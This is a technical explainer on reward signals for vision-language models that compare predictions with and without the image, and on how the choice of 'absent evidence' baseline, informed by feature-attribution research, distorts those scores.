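# Choosing what "absent evidence" means in rewards computed by removing a model's inputs

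## Rewards that compare a model with and without its evidence

A removal-based reward is a training signal that grows with the change in a model's output when part of its input is removed. The term here also covers terms in a loss function and weights on training examples. The removed part is the evidence, meaning whatever the answer should be based on, such as a photograph, a region of a diagram or a cited sentence. If a model gives the same answer to a question about a picture, with the same confidence, when the picture is removed, the answer probably came from patterns the model learned from text. A removal-based reward is meant to discourage that and to encourage grounding, which is reliance on the content of the evidence. Most of the examples below involve images, but the arithmetic is the same for documents.

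### The models and how they learn

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and produces text. It does so in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the image, the question and the tokens so far, and one token is drawn from that distribution. The probability of a whole response is the product of the steps, which *MIRL* (2026) writes as

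$$\pi_\theta(y \mid I, q) = \prod_{t} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid I, q, y_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the image, $q$ the question, $y$ the response and $\theta$ the model's adjustable parameters. (The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement-learning word for the model under training.) Products of hundreds of small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms and add. A probability of 1 has a log-probability of 0; a probability of 0.5 has −0.69, and 0.01 has −4.61.

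Reinforcement learning from checkable answers needs only questions with known solutions. The model writes a response, a simple program extracts the final answer, and the reward is 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of responses to each question, and each response gets an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight responses are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update makes the tokens in above-average responses more likely and those in below-average responses less likely. It also clips the size of each step, and many versions add a penalty for drifting from a frozen copy of the original model.

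Every token in a response gets the same advantage. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spotlight on Token Perception for Multi-Modal Reinforcement Learning* that a correct answer read off the diagram therefore gets the same reward as a correct guess, and the token that reports an angle gets the same credit as the connecting words around it. Removal-based scores are meant to distinguish these cases without human labels.

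### The dependence score

The basic measurement scores the same answer twice:

$$S(a) = \log p(a \mid q, E) - \log p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$$

Here $E$ is the evidence and $\varnothing$ is the absent state, the input that stands for missing evidence. The model only has to assign probabilities to the answer it already wrote, which takes a single extra pass through the network and doesn't require writing a second answer.

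*Staying VIGILant* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that calls an apple red because apples in text usually are, although the photograph shows a green one. With invented numbers, a model that gets this right might give "green" a probability of 0.8 with the photograph and 0.1 without it, and "red" 0.1 with the photograph and 0.8 without it. Everything else gets 0.1 in both cases. The dependence score of "green" is then log 0.8 − log 0.1 = log 8, or about 2.08. The score of "red" is −2.08, because the photograph makes it less likely.

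The other common version compares the two whole distributions instead of one answer's probability under each. Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does this:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \parallel Q) = \sum_v P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

If $P$ is the distribution given the photograph and $Q$ is the distribution in the absent state, the value for the apple example is 0.8 × 2.08 − 0.1 × 2.08 + 0, or about 1.46. This is the average of the dependence score over the answers the model would give with the evidence. It is zero when the distributions are equal and has no upper limit, because $Q(v)$ can be as close to zero as you like.

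*Not All Tokens See Equally* (2026) argues against using the change in entropy (how spread out a distribution is) to measure how much uncertainty the image removes, and the apple example shows why. The distributions with and without the image are equally concentrated, so the change in entropy is zero even though the favoured answer has flipped, whereas KL divergence detects the flip.

KL divergence loses the sign of the log-probability difference, though. If the model writes "red" with the green apple in the image, the log-probability difference is negative, but the divergence at that position is still 1.46. A large divergence means that the image changed the prediction, for better or worse. Another signal, normally the reward for a correct answer, has to distinguish the two.

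### PAPO as an example

Perception-Aware Policy Optimization (PAPO) is a useful example because it adds one such term to GRPO without changing the data or the reward. It appeared at ICLR 2026 and is covered in the documentation for TRL, Hugging Face's open-source training library.

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) motivate their method in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* with an error analysis. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with ordinary GRPO on about 39,000 image questions, then examined by hand 200 of its mistakes on four benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning. They classed 67% as perception errors, such as attaching the label *x* to the wrong side of a figure. The rest were faulty inferences, arithmetic slips and final answers that contradicted the working.

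They blame the GRPO objective, which contains no incentive to ground a response in the image. That seems only partly right, because a misread diagram usually leads to a wrong answer, and GRPO already gives no reward for wrong answers. But it rewards a correct answer equally whether or not the model used the diagram.

PAPO's remedy starts from a ratio, the probability of a response given the original image divided by its probability given a masked one:

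$$r = \frac{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I)}{\pi_\theta(o \mid q, I_{\mathrm{mask}})}$$

The logarithm of $r$ is the dependence score. To make the masked image, the method divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels and blackens each with probability 0.6, a setting that Wang and colleagues chose after comparing several. Training then maximises

$$\mathcal{J} = \mathcal{J}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} + \gamma \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, I) \parallel \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q, I_{\mathrm{mask}})\big)$$

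with a small weight $\gamma$ of 0.01 or 0.02. Some runs also carry entropy penalties, which guard against a collapse of training. The sign of the new term is worth noticing. GRPO's usual KL term is a penalty that holds the model close to its starting point, while PAPO's pushes two predictions of the same model apart.

Wang and colleagues report average relative gains of 4.4% to 17.5% overall, but a fairer summary is one to three percentage points. Mean accuracy rose from 47.9% to 49.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 58.8% to 61.7% for the 7-billion-parameter model. About three fifths of the larger model's gain comes from a single counting benchmark, which went from 73.9% to 89.8%. The 17.5% figure comes from a comparison with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, in which the 7-billion-parameter DAPO run collapsed late in training and finished at 55.0%, against 63.2% for PAPO. With an entropy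 penalty of its own, DAPO reached 62.3%.

There is stronger evidence that the gain is related to perception. It was larger on benchmarks whose question text gives few clues (8.0% versus 1.5% in the 7-billion-parameter GRPO comparison), and perception errors fell by 30.5% in a second manual review.

### Three uses of the score, and what each trains

The same network produces both terms of a dependence score, so any update can shift both. If the gradient, the calculation that determines which way each parameter moves, runs through the absent-state term, training can raise the score directly by making the model's evidence-free predictions worse. This can add far more to the score than improving the predictions made with evidence. Raising the probability of "green" from 0.8 to 1 with the photograph in place adds only 0.22 to the apple's score, while lowering it from 0.1 to 0.001 in the absent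 state adds 4.61. Lowering it further toward zero raises the score without limit.

PAPO uses the comparison as an objective to maximise, and its published formula lets training change the masked-image prediction directly. According to the released code's documentation (MikeWangWZHL, 2025, *PAPO*), however, the program by default does not recompute the masked-image log-probabilities during the update. They then act as fixed numbers, and the objective explicitly pushes only on the prediction with the full image. A switch restores the recomputation, which reportedly makes little difference to performance. Anyone reproducing PAPO should check which version they are running, because only the version with recomputation lets training change the masked-image prediction directly.

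A designer can also put the divergence into the reward itself. In an exploratory experiment, *VisualFLIP* (2026) masks only the region that the question depends on, sums the KL divergence over the response's tokens and adds the total to the accuracy reward. With a 7-billion-parameter model and a single random seed, this beat accuracy-only GRPO on both of the paper's metrics in three of four categories. GRPO treats a reward as a plain number, so no gradient reaches the masked state. The model can still learn to write responses on which its predictions with and without the region disagree, and because the term is a sum, longer responses can accumulate a larger total.

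**As a weight.** Huang and colleagues use the score to decide where the ordinary reward acts. Their method, Visually-Perceptive Policy Optimization (VPPO), computes a KL divergence for every token, using an image with about half its patches blackened. Most tokens score close to zero. VPPO updates the model only on the highest-scoring 40% of tokens in each response. It also multiplies each response's advantage by a factor that rises with the response's average score, from a minimum of 0.9.

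On eight benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with VPPO averaged 57.5%, against 55.0% with DAPO. Keeping a random 40% of tokens gave 54.8%, while selecting tokens by dependence alone gave 57.1%, so the dependence score evidently identifies tokens that matter. VPPO computes the score with the copy of the model from before the update, so no gradient passes through the masked image. The method does not reward dependence itself, because the factor also multiplies negative advantages. A wrong answer that depended heavily on the image is therefore penalized more than one that depended on it little.

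Two other methods also use the difference score to select tokens, without trying to maximize it. *Faithful-MR1* (2026) masks annotated regions to find the tokens whose predictions shift, then rewards correct responses in which the model concentrates its attention on the image at those tokens. *Focusing Where Vision Matters* (2026) uses the score in supervised training, keeping low-scoring tokens in the text but excluding them from the loss.

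Some methods turn the comparison into a ranking or a preference. *Harnessing Image Question Dependence for Better VLM Test-time Reinforcement Learning* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains on questions with no answer key. It measures how much each response's log-probability changes when the image is replaced with zeros, and again when the question is blanked out, then converts each change into a rank among responses to the same input. The lowest of image dependence, question dependence and confidence limits the reward. Ranking discards the size of the changes, so a very large change earns no more than first place. One 4-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 52.3% to 62.4%, although rewarding the majority answer already reached 61.3%.

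*SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar method for text. It chooses among candidate citations partly by how far a statement's log-probability drops when the cited sentences are deleted, then trains the model to prefer the chosen citations. Both methods use the reduced input only for scoring and never train the model on it directly.

Other methods make the two states themselves the things to be preferred. They build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a chosen response over a rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *mDPO*, found that DPO on image questions worked about as well on one hallucination benchmark with every image removed from the training data. Their fix was to add pairs in which the question and response stay the same and only the image differs. Xiao and colleagues set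 the model's normal state against a "blind" one, in which the text positions have no access to the image. Both losses have the same form, and with the terms rearranged it is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, [\, S_\theta(y) - S_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\beta$ a constant, and $S_\theta$ and $S_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the dependence scores of the model under training and of the reference. The gradient goes straight through the absent state.

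Xiao and colleagues intend this effect, since they want to penalise "blind confidence", on the grounds that a model should not be sure of what it has no access to. But some confidence without the image is sensible. Most apples in text are red, and training that makes a good guess less likely makes the model worse at guessing. Their loss partly limits this effect through a factor that shrinks as the gap between the states widens. At the apple's score of 2.08, the factor is already down to 0.03. mDPO adds a term that discourages the chosen response from becoming less likely, because a difference can grow even while both quantities being compared fall.

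### An input that somebody had to invent

All of these methods need a value for $p(a \mid q, \varnothing)$, the probability the model would give answer $a$ to question $q$ without the evidence. To predict without an image, a network built to take one needs either a substitute input or a change to its connections. PAPO supplies an image with black squares, He and colleagues supply zeros, and Xiao and colleagues keep the image but block the connections to it. The same answer from the same model can therefore get a different score under each method.

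The invented input may be off-distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so training did not determine how the model should respond to it. Suppose the question alone justifies a probability of 0.1 for "green", but the black squares disrupt the model's predictions and the probability drops to 0.01. The dependence score rises from 2.08 to 4.38, although the photograph contributes no more information than before. More than half of the new score is absent-state error, the part that comes from bad prediction in the absent state, and it can't be separated from the rest using the score alone.

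## Deciding what "without the evidence" should mean

The apple example assumed that 0.1 was the right probability for "green" without the photograph. To get such a probability, one could show the model a blank canvas, average its answers over many other photographs, or ask a model that has no access to photographs. Researchers argued about which method to use years before anyone used removal as a reward, because the same problem arises in feature attribution, which assigns each part of an input (a "feature") a share of the credit for a model's output.

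### Four meanings of absence

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) fits 26 explanation methods into one framework, partly by how each removes a feature. Here $f$ denotes the model, $x_S$ the features that stay visible and $X$ a random example from the data.

The option that takes the least compute is to replace the missing inputs with a fixed neutral value, $f(x_S, r)$, where $r$ is a constant such as zeros or grey pixels. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) use this as a comparison method in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, setting one feature at a time to zero and subtracting the new output from the original. They warn that the result depends strongly on how many features are removed at once.

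An interventional average, $\mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})]$, replaces the missing features with values from other examples, chosen without regard to the visible features, and averages the model's predictions. A conditional average, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, uses only values that could have occurred together with the visible features. Suppose the question is "What colour is the apple?" and we remove the whole photograph. The interventional average covers every photograph in the collection, including kitchens and motorbikes. The conditional average covers only photographs that someone might have asked this question about, nearly all of which contain apples. Both average the model's predictions over many photographs, whereas its prediction for a single blurry mean image is a fixed-input score, however that image was made.

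The remaining option is to give the model no access to the evidence at all. Some attribution methods train a separate model for every subset of features, so each model never receives the features outside its subset. With a large network, a designer can leave the image out of the prompt or block the network's connections to it.

Covert and colleagues state a minimum requirement for all of these: once a feature is removed, changing its original value must not change the output. Blurring doesn't meet this requirement, because a large shape such as a mountain remains visible. Covering the whole feature with black pixels does. But a model can meet the requirement and still make a terrible prediction, because the requirement only rules out the removed feature's influence on the output.

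### The dispute over averages

Much of the argument concerns Shapley values, a method from game theory that adds features one at a time, in every possible order, and credits each with its average effect on the output. This requires a prediction for every partial set of features. Lundberg and Lee's widely used SHAP method of 2017 defined that prediction as the conditional average but computed the interventional average, assuming for simplicity that features are independent.

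Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the approximation was right and the definition wrong. In their smallest example, a model has two binary inputs that always agree in the data. It returns the first, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so the second has no effect on the output. Conditional averages still give $x_2$ a Shapley value of 1/4 when both inputs are 1, because seeing $x_2$ reveals $x_1$. Interventional averages give it zero.

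Their general argument is causal. An explanation of a model is about a program whose inputs cause its output. Setting one input by hand doesn't change the others, so the others should keep their ordinary distribution. How the corresponding quantities affect each other in the world doesn't matter, because the experiment changes only the numbers that go into the program.

This experiment feeds the program combinations that never occur. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that such off-distribution inputs often produce wrong explanations. They tested this on synthetic data with a known correct explanation. Each example had 20 numbers. In normal examples, all 20 were noisy readings of one hidden bit, while in outliers the first five followed the opposite bit. The detector classified every example correctly, so those five numbers should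 get the most credit. Interventional averages got this wrong in a quarter of cases with minimal noise and in two thirds at the highest noise level, while conditional averages did far better. The task was well suited to showing the problem, because mixing two normal examples often creates an outlier, but blacking out squares in a photograph also creates an unnatural input.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to suppress its dependence on the entry for sex. The two versions' predictions agreed on 98.5% of the data. The interventional credit for sex fell to zero, while the conditional credit hardly changed. The zero is correct for someone asking which inputs the network reads, but it misleads someone auditing for discrimination, because the predictions still vary with sex through other entries.

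Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, criticise conditional averages on practical grounds. If every value in an example is unique in the data, conditioning on any one of them leaves only that example, and all features get equal credit regardless of what the model does. They fitted a linear model to data from 442 diabetes patients, and conditional averages credited all ten measurements even though the model used only three. Smoothing the data helps, but the result depends on the amount of smoothing. They prefer a fixed comparison input and prove a uniqueness theorem for it. Using one never credits an unused feature, needs no estimate of a distribution, and lets anyone see what the comparison was.

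This difficulty is much worse for images. A question about a diagram may occur only once in a dataset, with a single image. Averaging predictions over the images recorded with that question would return the original prediction, so the dependence score would be zero. A useful conditional average therefore needs some model of which other images could have accompanied the question.

Covert and colleagues favour the conditional average because it is the only option they find consistent with the ordinary rules of probability. Filling gaps with zeros, for example, is consistent with those rules only if hidden features always equal zero. They concede that conditional averages can make a feature look important when the model doesn't use it, and that an interventional method may suit a reader who wants to know how the model works.

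More recent work has mostly favoured conditional values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as standard in research on Shapley explanations, and *shapr* (2025) repeats the warning about implausible combinations. *InstaSHAP* (2025) adds that fixed inputs and interventional averages put too much weight on a model's algebraic form and too little on statistical structure. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) takes a different position and also counts a feature's indirect effects through other features. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that interventional and conditional values agree only when features are independent, and concludes that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

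### Which objection applies to a reward

A removal-based reward normally removes the evidence once, with everything else in place, whereas a Shapley value also counts cases where other inputs are missing. If a model ignores the image, its prediction is the same for every image that could accompany the question, so the conditional average equals the original prediction and the score is zero. In Janzing and colleagues' best-known counterexample, the unused input gets undeserved credit only at the step where the other input is also missing, so the counterexample doesn't count against a conditional reward that removes only the evidence.

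The same toy model causes a different problem when we remove the input it uses and leave the redundant one visible. The conditional average recovers the missing value exactly, so the score is again zero. This happens with a vision-language model when the text of a geometry problem states an angle that also appears in the diagram. A model that reads the angle from the diagram gets no conditional reward for doing so, because the text already contains it. An interventional average would reward the model, but only by pairing the text with diagrams that contradict it, so the score would also depend on how the model resolves contradictions.

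If the reward should measure what the evidence adds to the rest of the prompt, the absent state should give the conditional average. If it should encourage the model to look at the image even when the text suffices, interventional replacement is closer to that goal. Most of the math in this area, including the use of KL divergence, assumes the first goal, for which the error from a wrong absent state has an exact formula.

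### The score splits into information and error

Fix a question, and let evidence $e$ vary over everything that could have accompanied it. Let $p_e$ be the model's distribution over answers given $e$, let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_e$ over the possible evidence, and let $q$ be its prediction in a fixed absent state. For any answer $a$,

$$\log \frac{p_e(a)}{q(a)} = \log \frac{p_e(a)}{\bar p(a)} + \log \frac{\bar p(a)}{q(a)}$$

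Now average over answers drawn from $p_e$, and then over $e$. The left side becomes the average KL divergence. The first term on the right becomes the mutual information between evidence and answer, written $I(E;A)$, which is the average amount that one reveals about the other. The last term contains $e$ nowhere, so averaging over the evidence just turns $p_e$ into $\bar p$. The result is

$$\mathbb{E}_e\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_e \parallel q) = I(E;A) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \parallel q)$$

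The last term is the absent-state error. It is zero only if the model's prediction without the evidence equals the average of its predictions with it. Otherwise, the average score overstates the information.

For example, suppose a yes-or-no question is paired with one of two equally likely images. A grounded model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.1 for the other, so the average is 0.5. A second model ignores the image and always gives 0.5. The table shows their average scores in nats (units based on the natural logarithm) for two absent-state predictions.

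| Model | "Yes" in the absent state | Information | Absent-state error | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | 0.5 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.368 |
| Grounded | 0.05 | 0.368 | 0.830 | 1.198 |
| Ignores the image | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores the image | 0.05 | 0 | 0.830 | 0.830 |

With a bad enough absent state, the model that ignores the image gets more than twice the reward that the grounded model got with the fair absent state. If both models have the same absent-state prediction $q$, the grounded model's reward is still higher, by exactly 0.368. But training can shift $q$, so two models, or two stages of one training run, may not share it.

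A yes-or-no answer can carry at most log 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. An average score above that must include absent-state error, as both inflated scores in the table do.

The error varies between images and between answers, so GRPO doesn't remove it by subtracting the group's average reward. With $q$ at 0.05, the grounded model's KL score is 2.376 for the image that suggests "yes" and 0.021 for the one that suggests "no", although the two are equally informative. The error can even reverse the ranking of individual answers by dependence score. For the "no" image, the answer "no" gets −0.05 and "yes" gets 0.69, whereas under the fair absent state they get 0.59 and −1.61. A reward built on the distorted score would favour "yes" for both images because the absent state makes "yes" look improbable.

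The score also depends on whether the designer averages before or after taking the logarithm. If the designer replaces the image with one drawn at random from the same two and scores against that single prediction, the average score is 0.879 nats, even though every input is an ordinary image. To recover 0.368, the designer has to average the predictions before taking the logarithm.

The identity also holds for a response of many tokens, if one adds up the KL divergences at each position over responses that the model wrote with the image in view. The fair comparison at each position then averages over images that fit both the question and the text so far. If a response opens by describing the diagram, its later tokens depend little on the diagram itself, because the description stays in the text when the diagram is removed.

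### When part of the image stays visible

Random patch masking, the corruption in PAPO and several other methods, leaves some of the evidence in place. Call what remains $V$, including the pattern of the mask. The model's prediction for the masked image is $q_V$, and $\bar p_V$ is the average of its predictions over all the complete images that could lie behind $V$. If the method chooses the mask at random, without looking at the image or the answer, the same steps give

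$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_E \parallel q_V) = \big[I(E;A) - I(V;A)\big] + \mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_V \parallel q_V)$$

The bracketed term is the information lost by masking, and the fair absent-state prediction is now the conditional average. Covert and colleagues prove the case in which the model's absent-state prediction equals that average, so the error is zero. Their result, like the identity, does not require the model to be accurate, so a model that consistently misreads every diagram can have a high score with no absent-state error.

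Suppose that in the two-image example the visible patches identify the image half the time and reveal nothing otherwise. A model that uses them properly loses half of the information and scores 0.184. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.05 whenever it sees a black patch still scores 1.198, but 1.014 of that is now error. The error has grown because the model fails to use visible patches that could have given it the answer, and the score includes this failure as if it were dependence on the hidden patches.

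### Does the score give a lower bound?

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PRPO*, defend such a score with an information-theoretic argument. They hide about 60% of an image's patches to compute the score, then use it to weight tokens during training. They assume that heavy corruption makes the model revert to its "language prior", the prediction it would make from the text alone. If so, the KL divergence approximates the information that the image provides about the token. They conclude that the score "theoretically lower-bounds" the token's reliance on the uncorrupted image.

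The identity doesn't support that as a general claim. If the language prior equals $\bar p$ and the masked prediction equals the language prior, the average score is the mutual information itself, and there is no gap for a bound to describe. If the mask hides everything and the model predicts anything other than $\bar p$, the average score is an upper bound. With partial masking, it is a lower bound on $I(E;A)$ exactly when

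$$\mathbb{E}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p_V \parallel q_V) \le I(V;A)$$

In words, the absent-state error must not exceed the information that the visible patches still carry. This may well hold for a model that handles black squares well, but it depends on the particular model and mask and would have to be measured. The derivation simply assumes it. For an individual token there is no bound in either direction, as two equally informative images scored 2.376 and 0.021.

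This criticism is about how to interpret the score. A token weight only needs to pick out useful tokens, and it can do that without being a valid bound on anything. Whether the score is a valid bound matters more when a method rewards the model for a larger score.

### Training the scorer on masked inputs

One remedy is to train the model on masked inputs. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, which studies a different problem, how to reward an exploring agent for informative observations. One of their rewards compares a sequence model's predictions of later observations with and without an earlier one, which they replace with a mask token. They point out that a model trained only on natural sequences has never encountered this token, so its prediction may not match the true average over the possible values of the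 hidden observation. They propose masking past observations at random during training so that the model learns to predict that average. Their experiments don't test this proposal, because there they could delete the observation instead of masking it.

They are also somewhat reassured by the form of the reward, which subtracts one log-probability from another, so equal prediction errors in the two states cancel. In their setting the observations come from the environment, so error in the full state lowers the reward and error in the masked state raises it. This cancellation doesn't happen in the KL scores above. There the answers come from the model's own distribution with the evidence in place, so the score has no term for error in that state, and nothing offsets error in the state without the evidence.

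Masked training works because of the same identity. Suppose a scorer receives only $V$ and is trained to predict the answers that the model gives with the full image. Its average loss is the average KL score plus a quantity that the scorer can't affect. The scorer can't change the information term either, so it can reduce the loss only by reducing the absent-state error, and at the optimum $q_V = \bar p_V$. The fair absent state is thus the one that minimizes the score for a given model and a given amount of visible evidence. Rewarding a policy for a larger score works against this minimization, which is a reason to keep the scorer's parameters separate from the policy's.

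Covert and colleagues describe two ways to do the training. The first trains a separate "surrogate" to match the original model's full-input predictions from masked inputs. At its optimum, the surrogate gives the conditional average of those predictions, whether or not they are accurate. The second trains the original model on the task itself with masks in its training data, so one network handles both full and masked inputs. This gives the right average only if the model becomes optimal on both, which is a stronger assumption. Both methods require masks chosen independently of the example. A rule that always hides the most important-looking region breaks this condition, because the mask's position then gives information about what is under it.

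Frye and colleagues checked on a small problem that the target is reachable. They trained a separate random forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of ten yes-or-no features to predict whether people had used a particular drug. The features' contributions to accuracy agreed with the conditional explanation of a single forest trained on all ten. Nobody can retrain a vision-language model for every possible mask, so a single scorer has to learn to handle them all.

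A scorer can also go out of date. Reinforcement learning changes $p_e$, which changes $\bar p_V$, so a surrogate that matched the model at the start of training gradually becomes a wrong absent state for the model it scores. Elmoznino and colleagues raise a related worry that an improving policy may move into situations that a frozen predictor's training data barely covered. They suggest training the predictor and policy together, but caution that a changing reward may make learning unstable.

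## What research on explanations found about replacement values

Training and maintaining a separate scorer takes a lot of work and compute, so most designers replace the evidence with something simple, such as black squares, blur or noise. Attribution researchers have studied the same substitutes for years. They worked mostly with image classifiers, networks that assign a picture one label from a fixed set, and they did not train models to raise the resulting scores. Any conclusion about rewards drawn from their findings is therefore a prediction.

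### Where the replacement value enters

Occlusion, the simplest attribution method, replaces one part of the input and measures how far the output falls. Suppose the model is linear, so that its output is a weighted sum of pixel brightnesses. Replacing brightness $x_i$ with $r_i$ lowers the output by

$$w_i\,(x_i - r_i)$$

where $w_i$ is the pixel's weight. A pixel with brightness 0.9 and weight 2 gets a credit of 1.8 if black (0) replaces it, 0.8 if mid-grey (0.5) does and −0.2 if white (1) does, although the model and the picture are the same each time.

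Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, show that for linear models the replacement value even decides which attribution method wins a standard test. The deletion test removes pixels in the order of importance that a method assigns, and the best method is the one whose order makes the output fall fastest. If zeros replace the pixels, the best order ranks them by $w_i x_i$, which is occlusion's ranking. If the test adds random noise to each pixel instead, the original brightness drops out and only the weight matters. (Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises brightness on average. The best order then starts with the lowest weights, not the highest as their proposition has it, but the winner still changes with the replacement.)

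Integrated gradients, a widely used method, fades gradually from a replacement image $x'$ to the real image $x$. It adds up how sensitive the output is to each pixel along the way, then multiplies by how far that pixel had to change:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The credits $\phi_i$ add up to $f(x) - f(x')$ for every choice of $x'$, so a correct sum doesn't show that the choice was sensible. If $f$ is the log-probability of an answer and $x'$ is the absent state, that sum is the dependence score.

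A reward that removes the whole image uses only the total, so mistakes in dividing that total among pixels don't affect it. Those mistakes do matter for a reward that removes one region at a time.

### Black, grey and other constant colours

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) applied integrated gradients to an image classifier, using a black image as the replacement. The black parts of a killer whale got no credit for the label "killer whale". This is unavoidable because the formula multiplies each pixel's credit by $x_i - x'_i$, the difference between the pixel and its replacement, which is zero for a black pixel. In the paper's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but a method that uses zero to mean "missing" gives that reading no importance.

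Any other constant colour has the same problem with pixels that are already that colour. Giving every pixel the value farthest from its own avoids this, but the result resembles a photographic negative, which still contains a lot of information about the picture.

A reward that blackens regions is likely to give too little reward for answers read from dark areas. Painting black over a switched-off television changes nothing, so "the television is off" gets a dependence score of zero. Grey patches would cause the same problem for fog and concrete. Black lines on white paper should mostly avoid this problem, because a black square that covers a line also covers the white around it and so removes the contrast.

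Constant colours also create hard edges. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) used an optimiser to search for the smallest deletion that stops a classifier from recognising an object. They compared three kinds of deletion, which replaced parts of the image with an average colour, random noise or blur. In one picture of a pole against the sky, the optimiser lowered the score just as well by drawing sharp shapes in the sky with the constant colour instead of deleting the pole. In another, where it used all three kinds of deletion, it added swirls along the rim of a cup. They found that constant colours and noise produce such artefacts more than blur does, because sharp contrasts are easier to make with them.

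Hard-edged patches should therefore inflate the dependence score of any token whose prediction the edges disturb, even if the patch hides nothing relevant. Softening the edges should reduce the effect.

### Blur

Fong and Vedaldi preferred blur, partly because real photographs are sometimes blurry. But a blurred pixel is a weighted average of its neighbours, so a pixel that already resembles its neighbours hardly changes. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that attribution with blur therefore favours fine detail over large, even areas.

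A reward computed by blurring the image should credit answers that depend on fine detail but miss those that depend on layout. Blurring removes the price on a label or the numbers along an axis, so the model's confidence in answers that depend on them should fall. A blurred image still shows which of two people is taller and whether the scene is a beach or a forest, so a model that reads layout correctly would get almost no reward for it. This may not matter much on a dataset of charts and documents, but it should matter a lot on questions about spatial relations.

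Sturmfels and colleagues also compared replacement values on 1,000 images by removing the pixels ranked highest under each value. Samples from the training data and uniform noise did better than most other choices. Blur did as well as these when the test itself removed pixels by blurring. By analogy, a model trained with a blur-based reward should look better grounded in a blur-based test than in others, so a fair test needs a different corruption from the one used in training.

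### Noise and borrowed images

Random noise isn't blind to any single colour, but some replacement pixels happen to be close to the originals, and those pixels get no credit. This makes the resulting map speckled. Averaging over many draws of noise fixes this but takes more computation.

Uniform noise discards the original pixel value, while weak Gaussian noise centred on that value leaves the picture legible. Both kinds of noise are sampled independently for each pixel, although neighbouring pixels in a photograph are correlated.

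For rewards, weak noise should understate dependence on the evidence, since much of the evidence survives. Using a single draw of noise also makes the score partly random. GRPO compares responses within a group, so if each response is scored with a different draw, some of the differences between their scores will come from the noise. Using the same draw for the whole group should remove those differences, though the scores will still vary from one draw to the next.

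Other images from the dataset are the most natural-looking replacements. Expected gradients, a variant of integrated gradients, averages the attributions over many such images. It isn't blind to one fixed colour, but Sturmfels and colleagues found that it needs more samples to converge. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it also often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. This is to be expected, because another image differs from the original everywhere, including in the background.

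A reward that compares the original photograph with a borrowed one and sums the differences over all tokens is likely to favour responses that describe the setting. The phrase "in this outdoor scene" depends on the image even when the question is about the number on a shirt.

### Generated infill

Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used a generative model to fill each gap with content that fits the surroundings. This approximates the conditional average from the previous section. Their method searches for the smallest part of an image that is enough for a classifier to recognise the object when the generative model fills in the rest.

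The study compared six ways of filling in removed pixels, using 50,000 ImageNet images and two measures. Localisation error is the share of images in which a box around the selected pixels fails to match a human-drawn box around the object. The saliency metric is lower for a small box whose contents the classifier still recognises after they are cut out and enlarged. Lower is better for both.

| Fill | Localisation error | Saliency metric |
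|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 53.1% | 0.836 |
| Blur | 51.6% | 0.766 |
| Random colours | 50.8% | 0.728 |
| Average of nearby visible pixels | 46.7% | 0.543 |
| Variational autoencoder (a generative model) | 50.2% | 0.433 |
| Contextual-attention GAN (a stronger generative model) | 57.0% | −0.021 |

The strongest generator was by far the best on one measure and the worst on the other. Chang and colleagues argue that comparing results with human-drawn boxes is the less fair measure, because people box the whole bird, while a classifier may need only its head or may use the surroundings. That seems reasonable, but the case for infill then depends largely on one metric. They also note that the quality of the generator limits how well the method can work.

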